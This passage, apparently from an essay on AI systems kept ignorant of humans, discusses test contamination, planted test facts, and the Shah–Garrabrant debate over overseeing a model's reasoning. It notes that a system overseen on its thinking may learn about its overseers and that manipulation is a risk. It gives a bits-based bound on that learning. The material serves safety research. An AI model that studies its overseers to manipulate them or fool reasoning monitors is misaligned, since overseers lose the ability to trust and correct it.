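They also have to keep the questions and the copies' answers out of the training data for later models. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, adding questions from some standard tests to the training data just once raised a model's accuracy on them. Accuracy on new questions from the same tests mostly didn't improve, so much higher accuracy on old questions than on new ones would suggest a leak.

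Deleting a copy doesn't help with facts planted during pretraining. Developers can plant facts about people in a separate model, trained the same way but never released, although this means paying for another training run. They could plant facts about invented machines in the model they release. This probably wouldn't make the model worse at its work, since Wei and colleagues saw no loss of general ability when planted text made up 0.08% of the corpus.

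Separate copies don't solve a problem that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in a conversation with Garrabrant. People may want to oversee how a system thinks as well as what it produces, and a system that has to satisfy such overseers will probably learn about them. Shah thought this oversight could make AI much safer. He doubted that developers could succeed with systems that hardly model people, though he favoured steering AI towards subjects like physics and engineering. Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are different risks that both deserve work, and that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models.

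How much a model can learn from oversight depends on what the developers do with the results. If they inspect a finished model and change nothing, it learns nothing about them. If they train eight models and keep the one whose thinking they like best, their choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about their judgement to the model they keep. Training a model on a million yes-or-no ratings of its thinking could add up to a million bits. Developers who claim that a model is ignorant of people should therefore also report how often they used test results to choose between models or to train them.
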